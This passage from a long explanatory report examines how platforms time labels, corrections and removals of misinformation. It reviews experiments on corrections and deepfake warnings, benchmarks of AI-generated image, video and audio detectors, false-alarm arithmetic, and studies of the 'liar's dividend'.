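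India offers more recent examples, though most concern disputes that the courts have yet to settle. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes how posts by journalists, political parties and activists were removed with little opportunity to appeal. On 19 November, the Delhi High Court agreed to hear a petition from LiveLaw (2026), a legal news service, over two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings that users in India could no longer see. Six days later, an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the opposition party, asked the same court to strike down a central part of the rules on automated blocking. *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) attributes a surge in restrictions on Meta's platforms to those rules.

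These cases can't isolate the effect of the three-hour limit, because officials might have demanded the same removals under the old 36-hour rule, and automated blocking could cause errors under any deadline. But three hours leaves little time for a person to review an order. A critic quoted in The Nation Thailand's *India sets 3-hour deadline for platforms to remove unlawful content* (2026) called compliance "practically impossible", and the government gave no reason for shortening the limit.

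Users can hardly contest a removal if nobody tells them about the order behind it. The Indian rules don't require anyone to inform them, but a High Court has held that natural justice requires it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Notification would help people recover lawful posts, though perhaps only after most of the audience had lost interest.

Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately remove only obvious violations. For uncertain cases, platforms could reduce a post's visibility while reviewers assess it. Reports from trusted specialists could help reviewers find urgent cases, but these specialists are scarce.

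Limiting an illegal post's reach during a review could prevent more views than removing it sooner without a limit. Suppose a platform receives a report one hour after publication, immediately cuts the post's further views by 80% and removes it after a 24-hour review. With a half-life of 6.25 hours, this would prevent about 73% of the post's total views. Removing the post three hours after the report, with no earlier limit, would prevent 64%.

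However, a lawful post that the review cleared would still lose about 67% of its normal views unless the platform promoted it again afterwards. That is slightly more than it would lose if the platform wrongly removed it after three hours. Anyone could therefore suppress a news report or a campaign video by reporting it at the right moment.

A milder limit would block fewer views of illegal posts, but also fewer views of lawful ones. Halving further views during the review would prevent about 48% of an illegal post's views and about 42% of a lawful post's. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many reports are correct and how much harm each kind of post does. A platform could apply the strongest limits only to fast-growing posts with good evidence against them, but it would need some of that evidence within the first few hours.

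## Experiments on belief after a correction or warning

A label or fact-check reduces harm only if it changes what people believe or do. Unlike counts of views and reposts, psychological experiments can show what happens to belief, because researchers decide who sees a falsehood, who sees the correction and when. The results help to estimate two terms in the harm formula: e, the effect on later viewers, and p, the repair among earlier ones.

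### Why people keep using a retracted claim

The classic experiment on the continued influence effect uses a story about a warehouse fire. In Johnson and Seifert's 1994 version, participants read a series of short reports. An early report implies that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later one corrects this by stating that the closet was empty. When participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the flammable materials. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, which describes the method, even people who demonstrably remember the correction do this.

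Experimenters compare people who read the correction with two other groups. One reads the story without the correction, and the other never reads about the flammable materials. People who read a correction typically rely on the false cause less than the group that got no correction, but often more than the group that never read about it (*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*).

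One explanation is that readers build a mental model of the event as a chain of causes and effects, and the correction leaves a gap in it. They fall back on the flammable materials because the story is unsatisfying without a cause for the fire. If this is right, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, such as arson.

*Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* tested this prediction with a story in which the false detail was a minivan. Participants mentioned the minivan an average of 1.29 times when the correction offered no alternative and 0.72 times when it offered one, a drop of 44%. The wording of the correction had a larger effect. Participants mentioned the minivan an average of 0.56 times when the correction addressed it directly and, assuming groups of equal size, about 1.45 times when it did so only indirectly.

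The other explanation is a failure of memory. *Debunking health myths on the internet* describes how the falsehood and the correction both stay in memory and compete, so a question can bring back the falsehood without the correction. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* sets out a theory in which readers connect new information with old when both are active in the mind at once. On this explanation, a correction should work better if it repeats the claim it corrects, and it should become less effective over time if people forget it sooner than the falsehood.

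Both explanations are probably partly right, though the mental-model account has had more consistent support. It also suggests that fast detection has limits. Software might show within seconds that the mayor's video is fake, but viewers would still not know whether the water is safe. A correction that fills this gap needs a test result or a statement from the water company, which takes longer to get.

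### How much influence remains

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find that corrections work but usually leave some of the misinformation's influence behind, though their estimates of how much vary. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 attempts to correct misinformation and found a moderate effect on belief, a correlation of 0.35. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) measured the influence that remained after correction in 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05, which was barely statistically significant.

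These effects are about 0.75 and 0.10 standard deviations, which would mean that a correction removes nearly 90% of a falsehood's influence. That estimate is crude because the two averages come from different sets of studies, and it is probably too high for everyday falsehoods. Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.48 when researchers had invented the misinformation but only 0.14 when it came from the real world. Corrections also had less effect on political misinformation (0.15) than on health misinformation (0.27).

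A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin found an average "debunking" effect of 0.11 standard deviations for scientific misinformation, which was not significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this figure pooled how far corrections lowered false beliefs, counted as positive, with how much false belief remained, counted as negative. Such an average can make corrections look useless even when they lower false beliefs.

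Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, although the diet half worked. When Simmons separated the two quantities in the same data, corrections lowered false beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations and left 0.39 standard deviations of the misinformation's influence, which would mean they removed about 55% of it. But Simmons warns against citing either number, because the studies differ so much and some may be invalid.

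In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooling partly on the grounds that only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities. They put the separate effect of corrections at 0.39 and said they had never suggested it was zero. They also found signs of selective publication. Studies in which corrections failed and studies in which little false belief remained both seem to be missing from the data.

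These averages are too rough for a precise estimate, but a correction that removes at least half of a falsehood's influence clearly helps the people who read it. However, few of the people who already saw the falsehood may read the correction. If one in ten of them reads it and it removes half of the influence, p is 5%, the value assumed earlier for notes on X. Doubling the number who read it would raise p to 10%, and so would removing all of the influence on the original one in ten.

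### Corrections before, during and after exposure

The timing of a correction can change how well it works on each person. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,683 people (*Timing matters when correcting fake news*, 2021). Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, some with it, and some immediately after it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

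Tags shown after the headlines worked best, reducing misclassification a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown with the headlines. Tags shown before the headlines made little difference, as misclassification rose by 6.6% in one experiment and fell by 5.7% in the other.

Brashier and colleagues see this as evidence for the memory explanation. If false beliefs persisted because people refuse to change their minds, a tag before the headline should have worked best, since readers would have had no belief to change. A tag that follows a judgement acts as feedback, and people remember feedback well, especially when it surprises them. The advantage of a later tag might be smaller for someone who scrolls past a headline without judging it.

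Delay can still do harm despite these results. In this experiment, "afterwards" meant that the tag appeared straight after each headline, and everyone in the tagged groups saw both. Nobody could pass on a false headline before its tag appeared. On a platform, a delay lets more people see the post without a correction, and many of them will never see the correction.

Suppose a platform can either label a post from the start or later send a correction to people who have seen it. Based on the misclassification figures, the correction would have to reach about 34% of viewers to do as much good as the label. But for false headlines alone, tags lowered belief by 0.123 points when shown afterwards and by 0.081 points when shown with the headline, a difference that could be due to chance. On those figures, the correction would have to reach about two thirds of viewers, and more if some of them had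 already shared the post.

Later tags strengthened belief in true headlines much more than earlier tags did, which explains much of their overall advantage. Social media labels usually mark only doubtful posts, so a platform would get less of this benefit.

### Delays of days between exposure and correction

A two-day delay may not make a correction less effective for the person who reads it. *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2020) compared corrections that came minutes after a mistaken news report with corrections that came two days later. *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Jia, 2024) reports that the delay did not significantly affect belief or the inferences people drew, and cites a similar result from another team.

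Jia found that corrections were less effective after a week's delay in some comparisons. In the first of two studies, 86 students read short news stories and stories about campus life, then read a correction that gave an alternative explanation, either immediately, a day later or a week later. Those who waited a week relied more on the false information in their inferences than the other two groups. A one-day delay made no significant difference. In the second study, in which the corrections came from an authority, a week's delay was worse than a day's but not significantly worse than no delay.

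This evidence is weak, since each group had only 25 to 31 students and the study had no proper control groups. But Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well after a delay, or when people had seen the falsehood several times before the correction. Outside the laboratory, delay and repetition often occur together, because a longer wait gives people more chances to see the claim again.

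Experiments with real falsehoods don't settle the matter. Coppock and colleagues (2023) ran eight panel experiments with 17,681 people during the 2020 US election campaign, using 21 widely shared pieces of misinformation and fact-checks of them. On average, the experiments took place 13 days after the misinformation first appeared. But participants saw the misinformation during the experiment, so those 13 days were not a delay between exposure and correction.

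When a correction is delayed by a day or two, the main harm probably comes from the extra exposure to the false claim, since the correction still works about as well on each reader as an immediate one would. Professional fact-checks often take close to a week, so they may also lose some of their effect on each reader.

### How long a correction lasts

The effect of an early correction can wear off before the belief matters, though studies disagree about how soon this happens. Porter and Wood reported in 2021 that most effects of the fact-checks they tested in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom were still visible more than two weeks later. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an American Psychological Association consensus statement, cites experiments in these four countries as evidence that debunking works across cultures. But Carey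 and colleagues found in 2022 that the effects of COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Great Britain and Canada did not last.

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) describes two panel experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but lost most of their effect within two weeks. The effect began to weaken after about five to seven days, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*. Short reminders to think about whether claims were accurate sustained the effect for up to two weeks without repeating the fact-check.

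The effect of warnings about false political headlines also seems to fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) tested a strongly worded warning shown before the headline. The warning helped at first, but partisan bias returned over the following two weeks.

A correction's effect can seem to fade more than it does if researchers follow only the people who saw the correction. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who saw false claims with a fact-check gave them an average belief rating of 1.92 in an immediate test and 3.82 in a delayed one. Among people who saw only the claims, the rating also rose, from 3.88 to 5.06. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.96 to 1.24, so nearly two thirds of the correction's effect survived.

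If corrections fade, their best timing depends on when people will act on the belief. Suppose a fake video appears 20 days before an election and a correction loses half of its effect every week. A correction one day after the video would have about 15% of its effect left on election day, while one 14 days after the video would have about 55%. Waiting would still be a mistake, because an early correction also stops some people from sharing the video. A platform could get both benefits by correcting early and reminding people shortly before the vote.

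### A warning before the video starts

A perfect detector would remove the delay, because a platform could warn viewers before they played a video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested such a warning in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

In the first two experiments, participants watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local government official, appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. The team filmed a real version with an actor and made a deepfake by replacing the actor's face with someone else's. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

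Some participants first read a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table shows the average ratings in the second experiment.

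| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Control, words inaudible | −0.29 | not tested | not tested |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control. With the specific warning, the increase was still 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence.

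The specific warning looks slightly less effective if one counts people instead of averaging ratings. The share who judged Carter guilty because of the video was 86.5% without a warning, 47.1% with the specific warning and 10.4% in the control group, so by this measure the warning removed about 52% of the video's influence.

In the first experiment, which was simpler, the 75 people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for the 100 who saw the control video. The third experiment used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that she had eaten meat. People who saw this deepfake with a warning gave an average rating of 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw a real version without a warning. This experiment had no control video, so the share of the video's influence that the warning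 removed is unknown.

Distrust of the warning can't fully explain the video's remaining influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said they thought the video was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole group. In the second, the average was 0.43 among the 47 people who had seen either warning and thought the deepfake was fake. But some of them may only have answered "maybe", and someone unsure whether a video is fake has some reason to take it into account.

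Participants also relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Among those who had seen the specific warning and recognised the deepfake, 62% to 80% mentioned something in the video, such as visual defects, while 20% to 43% mentioned the warning. If better AI tools leave fewer defects, the same warning may convince fewer people. Among people given a specific warning, 82% thought the face-swapped video in the second experiment was fake, and 60% thought the AI-generated video in the third experiment was fake.

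### What an instant warning could achieve

If every deepfake carried a warning before anyone watched it, the coverage and the remaining share in the harm formula would both be 100%. If harm is proportional to the guilt rating, e is about 0.63, so even perfect, immediate detection would leave about 37% of the harm.

A slower but stronger measure could prevent as much harm. Removing a post prevents 63% of the harm if 63% of its views are still to come and nobody gets around the removal. A platform would have to remove a post within about four hours if its views decay exponentially with a half-life of 6.25 hours, or in a little under an hour if the half-life is 80 minutes.

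Today's labels would also prevent more harm if they were more persuasive. If notes on X removed 63% of the harm from each later view, instead of the 30% assumed earlier, they would prevent about 4.7% of the harm across all posts with a proposed note, up from 2.75%.

The estimate of 63% is imprecise because the groups in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people. Judging by the reported test statistics, the difference of 0.91 points between the warned group and the control has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The true share that the warning removed could therefore range from about a third to nine tenths.

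Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge a problem with how they framed the task. Participants judged a fictional man from a deepfake that was itself part of the fiction, so some may have become confused and treated the confession as part of the plot, as they would in a film. None of the participants' written explanations suggested such confusion, but the team could not rule it out.

The attention check in the first two experiments may also have exaggerated the remaining influence. It excluded people who couldn't say where Carter had hidden the money, which he reveals at the end of the video. Anyone who stopped listening because of the warning would probably have failed it.

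However, the warning was much easier to notice than a typical label, and participants gave their ratings right after the video. Brashier and colleagues found that tags shown before a headline had almost no benefit a week later. If a deepfake warning fades in the same way, it will remove much less than 63% of the influence in the long run.

### Attempts to strengthen the warning

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claims she saw a local politician driving the car. Before the video, some read that it had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was likely to be false.

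The warning lowered belief in the politician's guilt in both experiments, but people who saw it still gave higher guilt ratings than a control group that had read only about the accident. Each group had about 250 people, so this is much stronger evidence that a deepfake can keep some influence despite a warning. The scenario was still fictional, so the doubt about task framing remains.

The team tried to make the warning more effective by making the witness less credible. In the first experiment, she spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that people often trust foreign accents less. But the Indian-accented video was more convincing. British participants may have heard flaws more easily in an artificial voice with a familiar accent.

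In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The hostile introduction lowered guilt ratings, but the warning had a larger effect when the witness seemed credible, perhaps because there was more belief to remove. Together, the warning and the hostile introduction removed only about half of the video's effect.

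Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation may have persisted because rejecting it left a gap in people's mental models. Someone had driven the car away, and the politician was the only suspect. If this explanation is right, naming the real driver might help more than attacking the witness's credibility, but neither experiment tested this.

*Did he or didn't he?* pooled three experiments and found no conclusive evidence that retracted misinformation about a person continued to affect how much participants liked that person or what they inferred about them. The estimate for inferences was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.52, so a moderate effect remains possible. An accusation that explains a specific event may be harder to correct than a general bad impression.

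Explaining what is wrong with AI-generated content may work better than warning about its source. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, an advance warning did not significantly reduce how much people relied on a misleading AI-generated article, but a correction after they had read it did. Walter and Murphy likewise found a larger effect for rebuttals (a correlation of 0.38) than for forewarnings (0.16). A platform could show a warning immediately and add an explanation once someone has checked the facts.

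### Wrong warnings about real videos

A platform that rushes to warn people will sometimes flag a real video. To test the effect of such a mistake, Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that the genuine confession was a deepfake. In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was 1.29 with this false warning and 2.18 without it, and the warning removed about 36% of the real video's influence. There was no clear evidence that warnings affected the real video less than the deepfake, but the groups were so small that a sizeable difference could have been missed.

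The third experiment gave a weaker result. The false warning lowered the average rating for the real video from 2.00 to 1.56, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, the experiments suggest that a false warning can weaken belief in true evidence, but they don't establish by how much. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by claiming the recording is a deepfake, a tactic researchers call the "liar's dividend".

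A high false-positive rate could make warnings do more harm than good. Suppose one video in 100 is fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the real videos. Among 10,000 videos, it would correctly flag 90 fakes and wrongly flag 495 real ones. In the second experiment's ratings, a correct warning lowered false belief by 1.52 points and a wrong one lowered true belief by 0.89. If every video had the same size audience, the total loss of true belief would be about three times the reduction in false belief.

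The two would balance at a false-positive rate of about 1.6%, if losing a point of true belief does as much harm as gaining a point of false belief. Waiting for more evidence would reduce wrong warnings, but more people would see the fakes without a warning.

Generic warnings don't label a particular video as fake, but they can still reduce the influence of real evidence. In the second experiment, the generic warning lowered the guilt rating for the real video from 2.18 to 1.49, although it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake. It lowered the rating for the deepfake almost as much as the specific warning did. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against generic warnings because such warnings may encourage distrust of all video.

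### From belief to behaviour

Harm often depends on what people do, but researchers in these experiments mainly asked participants what they believed. In their first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky came closer to measuring behaviour by asking whether Carter was suitable for a public position. On a scale where higher numbers mean less suitable, people who saw the deepfake with a warning rated him 1.45 on average, compared with 0.13 in the control group. A deepfake could therefore damage someone's career prospects even when viewers are warned about it, although the participants didn't have to vote or hire anyone.

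Belief and behaviour don't always change together. Clark and Lewandowsky cite an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels on AI-generated content lowered belief in it but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. Alani and Burel mention some studies in which a single exposure to misinformation made its claims seem more accurate a week later, and another that found no resulting change in behaviour.

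A correction can also reduce sharing without changing belief. Community Notes on X roughly halve later reposts, but the data don't show whether readers stopped believing the posts. Some may have still believed a claim but stopped sharing it because they didn't want to look foolish. The note would then reduce other people's exposure to the claim even if it did little to change its readers' beliefs.

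A warning can prevent more or less harm than its effect on belief suggests. An employee who still half believes a cloned voice after a warning may call the manager to check before sending any money, which stops the fraud. In a close election, a voter who still half believes after a warning that a candidate took a bribe may choose someone else, in which case the warning did not change that vote.

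## Tests of tools that detect AI-generated media

A platform that wants to warn people before they watch a deepfake has to recognise it at upload, and only software is fast enough to do that. A detector gives its estimate for each file as a score, often within seconds, and the platform flags every file that scores above a threshold it has chosen.

### How detectors work

Most image detectors are neural networks that learn from large collections of real and AI-generated pictures. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches. Some detectors pick up the faint traces that generators leave in the pixels. Others add a small classifier to a network that already recognises what pictures show. Vision-language models, chatbots that can process images, can also flag an image because the scene is implausible.

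Video detectors examine single frames, the changes between frames, or both. Audio detectors analyse the raw sound wave or how its frequencies change over time. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Lee and colleagues note that developers typically design video detectors to find fake faces, so a clip with an altered object or location is harder to catch.

Recall is the fraction of fakes that a detector flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a file raises recall but also the false-positive rate. AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic file. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

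A detector's score may not be enough for a verdict, even if it arrives within seconds, because the decisive evidence is often outside the file. Yu and colleagues note that a small edit to a photograph may be discovered only days later, when a reporter finds the original or the creator explains the change. Detectors also lag behind new generators because someone has to collect and label new fakes before a detector can learn from them. Software that checks a file in two seconds may therefore not recognize a new kind of fake until months after it appears.

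### Laboratory scores and real fakes

Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free detection site. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Three video detectors had an average AUC of 0.93 on the research datasets that their developers had used, but 0.55 on the new material. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.51 for three audio detectors and from 0.97 to 0.54 for three image detectors.

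The best commercial detectors did better, with 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. Human analysts disagreed with each other on fewer than 10% of files, so the team estimated that at least 90% accuracy should be possible.

Retraining on part of the new material greatly improved some detectors. The AUC of one audio detector, AASIST, rose from 0.43 to 0.91, and that of a video detector, GenConViT, rose from 0.63 to 0.82. The image detectors hardly improved on average. Even after retraining, the audio detectors missed many more fakes with background music, which is common in deepfakes.

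Chrysidis and colleagues collected posts with Community Notes and used them to test how six detectors fared as generators improved. The test set contained 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of authentic but miscaptioned images from the same years. The table covers two specialised detectors, RINE and B-Free, and two vision-language models.

| Detector | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 | False-positive rate, whole period | Accuracy, whole period |
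|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% | 65.5% |

GPT-5-mini, another vision-language model, was the most accurate of the six, at 69.9%. It caught 55.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the authentic images. False-positive rates hardly changed over the three years, so accuracy fell almost entirely because the tools missed more fakes. By late 2025, RINE's accuracy was 54.0%, little better than chance.

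The team labeled the images using keywords and Gemma 3, which was given the text of the notes, so Gemma 3 may have had an advantage in the test. A manual check confirmed about nine in ten of the labels. Label errors probably make all these scores somewhat too low, but they could explain the decline only if they had become more common over time.

### Newer images and videos

Images from recent generators are still difficult to detect. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares 12 detectors, none of which was more than 76.4% accurate on images from GPT-Image-2. One of them, B-Free, was 72.1% accurate on those images but 98.9% accurate on images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. B-Free was even less accurate, at 60.2%, on images from the older GPT-Image-1.5, so a generator's age isn't the only factor.

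Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model, performed best overall, detecting 60.0% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. Another detector, B-Free, detected 36.3% and wrongly flagged 3.1%. On 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors gave the wrong answer.

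Good results on older tests did not carry over to the new images. The team's own detector, PE-518, averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight other collections of real and AI-generated images, but scored 60.6% on the new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on fakes and the accuracy on real photographs.

The general-purpose models succeeded partly because of context. When the team cropped the surrounding post out of 126 images, GPT-5.6-sol's recall fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. In one case, the crop removed the watermark of Sora, an AI video generator. Another model, Kimi-K3, correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

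Such knowledge is seldom available in the first hour after an event, when a verdict would prevent the most exposure. Some of the images may also have been in the models' training data, so the models could do worse on a new fake. But the team ran them with little or no extended reasoning, and such models can probably do better than 60%.

Small edits were the hardest to catch. The team had the originals of 20 edited images, and in 17 of these pairs most detectors classified both versions as real. One edit erased two parked vehicles from a photograph submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors told the two versions apart.

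The results for video are worse. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues used nine recent generators to make 16,056 clips, each starting from the first frame of a real video of a war, disaster or other major event. This makes the test difficult but is also a plausible way to fake footage. Seven conventional detectors had an average AUC between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes on average, about as many as flagging 5% of videos at random would catch.

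Resharing can make detection even harder. Liang and colleagues also tested multimodal models trained specifically to detect AI video. The models' average recall fell from 46.0% to 1.4% when the clips went through a simulation of how sharing changes videos. Scanning the original upload may therefore work much better than scanning the copies that spread afterwards.

### How well people do

People aren't reliably better than software. Reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues recognised 68.6% of clips from open-source generators as AI-generated, but only 52.9% of clips from closed-source generators and 40.7% of clips from one of these, Seedance 2.0. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses data in which people judged portraits correctly about 85% of the time, but those images came from older generators, and the best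 vision-language models now do better than people.

In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), Elmas studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community that debates whether images, videos and recordings are real. The community correctly judged 72.3% of 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer. It missed 24 of 119 AI items and wrongly called 55 of 166 real ones AI. The odds of mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month over the year of the study.

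The community's verdict appears 12 hours after a post, which leaves time for discussion. If a fake had the same 6.25-hour half-life as noted posts on X, about a quarter of its spread would happen after the verdict.

Tracing where a file came from may help more than looking at it more closely. Only 4% of the reasoned comments Elmas studied included an attempt to trace the source. Chandra and colleagues' analysts searched for original sources and trustworthy reports as well as visual flaws, which probably explains some of their agreement. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a 30-minute training session made US intelligence analysts better at telling real images from AI-generated ones.

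### Rare fakes and false alarms

Most uploads aren't harmful fakes, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one upload in 1,000 is a harmful fake, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of a million uploads, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful fakes and 9,990 other files. Only about 8% of the flagged files are harmful fakes.

In general, if q is the fraction of uploads that are harmful fakes, s is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

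share of flagged files that are harmful fakes = q·s/[q·s + (1 − q)·f]

A higher threshold raises this share but lets more fakes through. The table shows the trade-off for the same detector, assuming the scores of harmful fakes and of other files follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-positive rate | Harmful fakes caught, out of 1,000 | Other files flagged, out of 999,000 | Harmful fakes as a share of flagged files |
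|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 975 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 698 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 456 | 100 | 82% |

Current detectors do worse than this hypothetical one. If a detector performed as Gemini-3.8-Flash did on Yu and colleagues' images, about 4% of the files it flagged would be harmful fakes. If it performed as GPT-5-mini did on the images from X, about 0.4% would be.

The false-positive rate also depends on which authentic images researchers use. B-Free wrongly flagged 3.1% of the photographs that Yu and colleagues gathered from credited sources such as archives, but 27.8% of the authentic images in the test by Chrysidis and colleagues, who used images circulating on X, where copies are often compressed or cropped. Label errors may explain some of the gap, but a platform should still expect more false alarms on its own uploads than on clean photographs.

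Automatic removal at upload is therefore rarely safe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the hypothetical detector would remove about 11 other files for every harmful fake. Commercial tools make such mistakes too. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

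Sending the flagged files to reviewers is safer, but they would have to check 10,890 files per million uploads, or about 1%, to find 90% of the harmful fakes. At five minutes per file, that would take roughly 900 hours.

Fakes also keep spreading during review. If reviewers are always right but take six hours, and posts have a half-life of 6.25 hours, removal after review prevents about 46% of the harm. Automatic removal at a false-positive rate of 0.01% would also prevent about 46%, because it acts at once but catches only half as many fakes. A platform could do both, removing the highest-scoring files immediately and reviewing the rest of those flagged at the 1% threshold. That would prevent about 68% of the harm, but it would wrongly remove about 100 files per million uploads.

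These figures depend on the detector having 90% recall. With 60% recall, removal after a six-hour review would prevent only 31% of the harm.

A platform can make better use of its reviewers if it ranks posts by the harm they might still do. A post with an 8% chance of being a harmful fake and 100,000 views still to come represents 8,000 expected views of a harmful fake. A post with an 80% chance and 1,000 views to come represents only 800, so reviewers should check the less suspicious post first. Even a mediocre detector can help with this ranking, as long as fakes tend to score higher than other posts.

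### What a perfect detector would leave undecided

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated media would not be enough for a platform to decide which posts to remove. If 5% of uploads contained AI-generated media and one upload in 1,000 was a harmful AI fake, the detector would flag 50,000 files per million uploads, and only 2% of those would be harmful fakes. Someone would still have to judge whether each flagged file was a joke, an advertisement, an illustration or a deception.

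Editing makes the category of AI images even less useful as a guide to deception. Yu and colleagues include AI-enhanced photographs in it, but a sharpened picture of a real event may mislead nobody. A perfect detector of AI images would also miss authentic pictures with false captions, the largest group in the posts Chrysidis and colleagues collected. Finding these requires checking the claim against the picture's time, place and source.

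### The liar's dividend

The existence of convincing fakes can also help people dismiss true evidence. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a politician made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read a false denial from the politician, which either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. Others read no response.

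When participants had only read about the scandal, the two kinds of denial raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the denials cut the share of participants who opposed the politician from 44% to 32–34%. Supporters of the other party also became less hostile. The denials generally did not reduce trust in the media.

Denials were much less effective against video. Two experiments each tested two kinds of denial, and only one of the four comparisons showed a clear benefit. In that case, the politician blamed opponents shortly after the 2022 midterm elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of deepfakes or stronger partisan feeling might explain this exception. They ran the experiments in 2021 and 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available.

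A later test found a larger effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), Grohmann, Halle and Appel report an experiment from early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched real footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. The two politicians' leadership ratings averaged 4.39 and 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after an apology.

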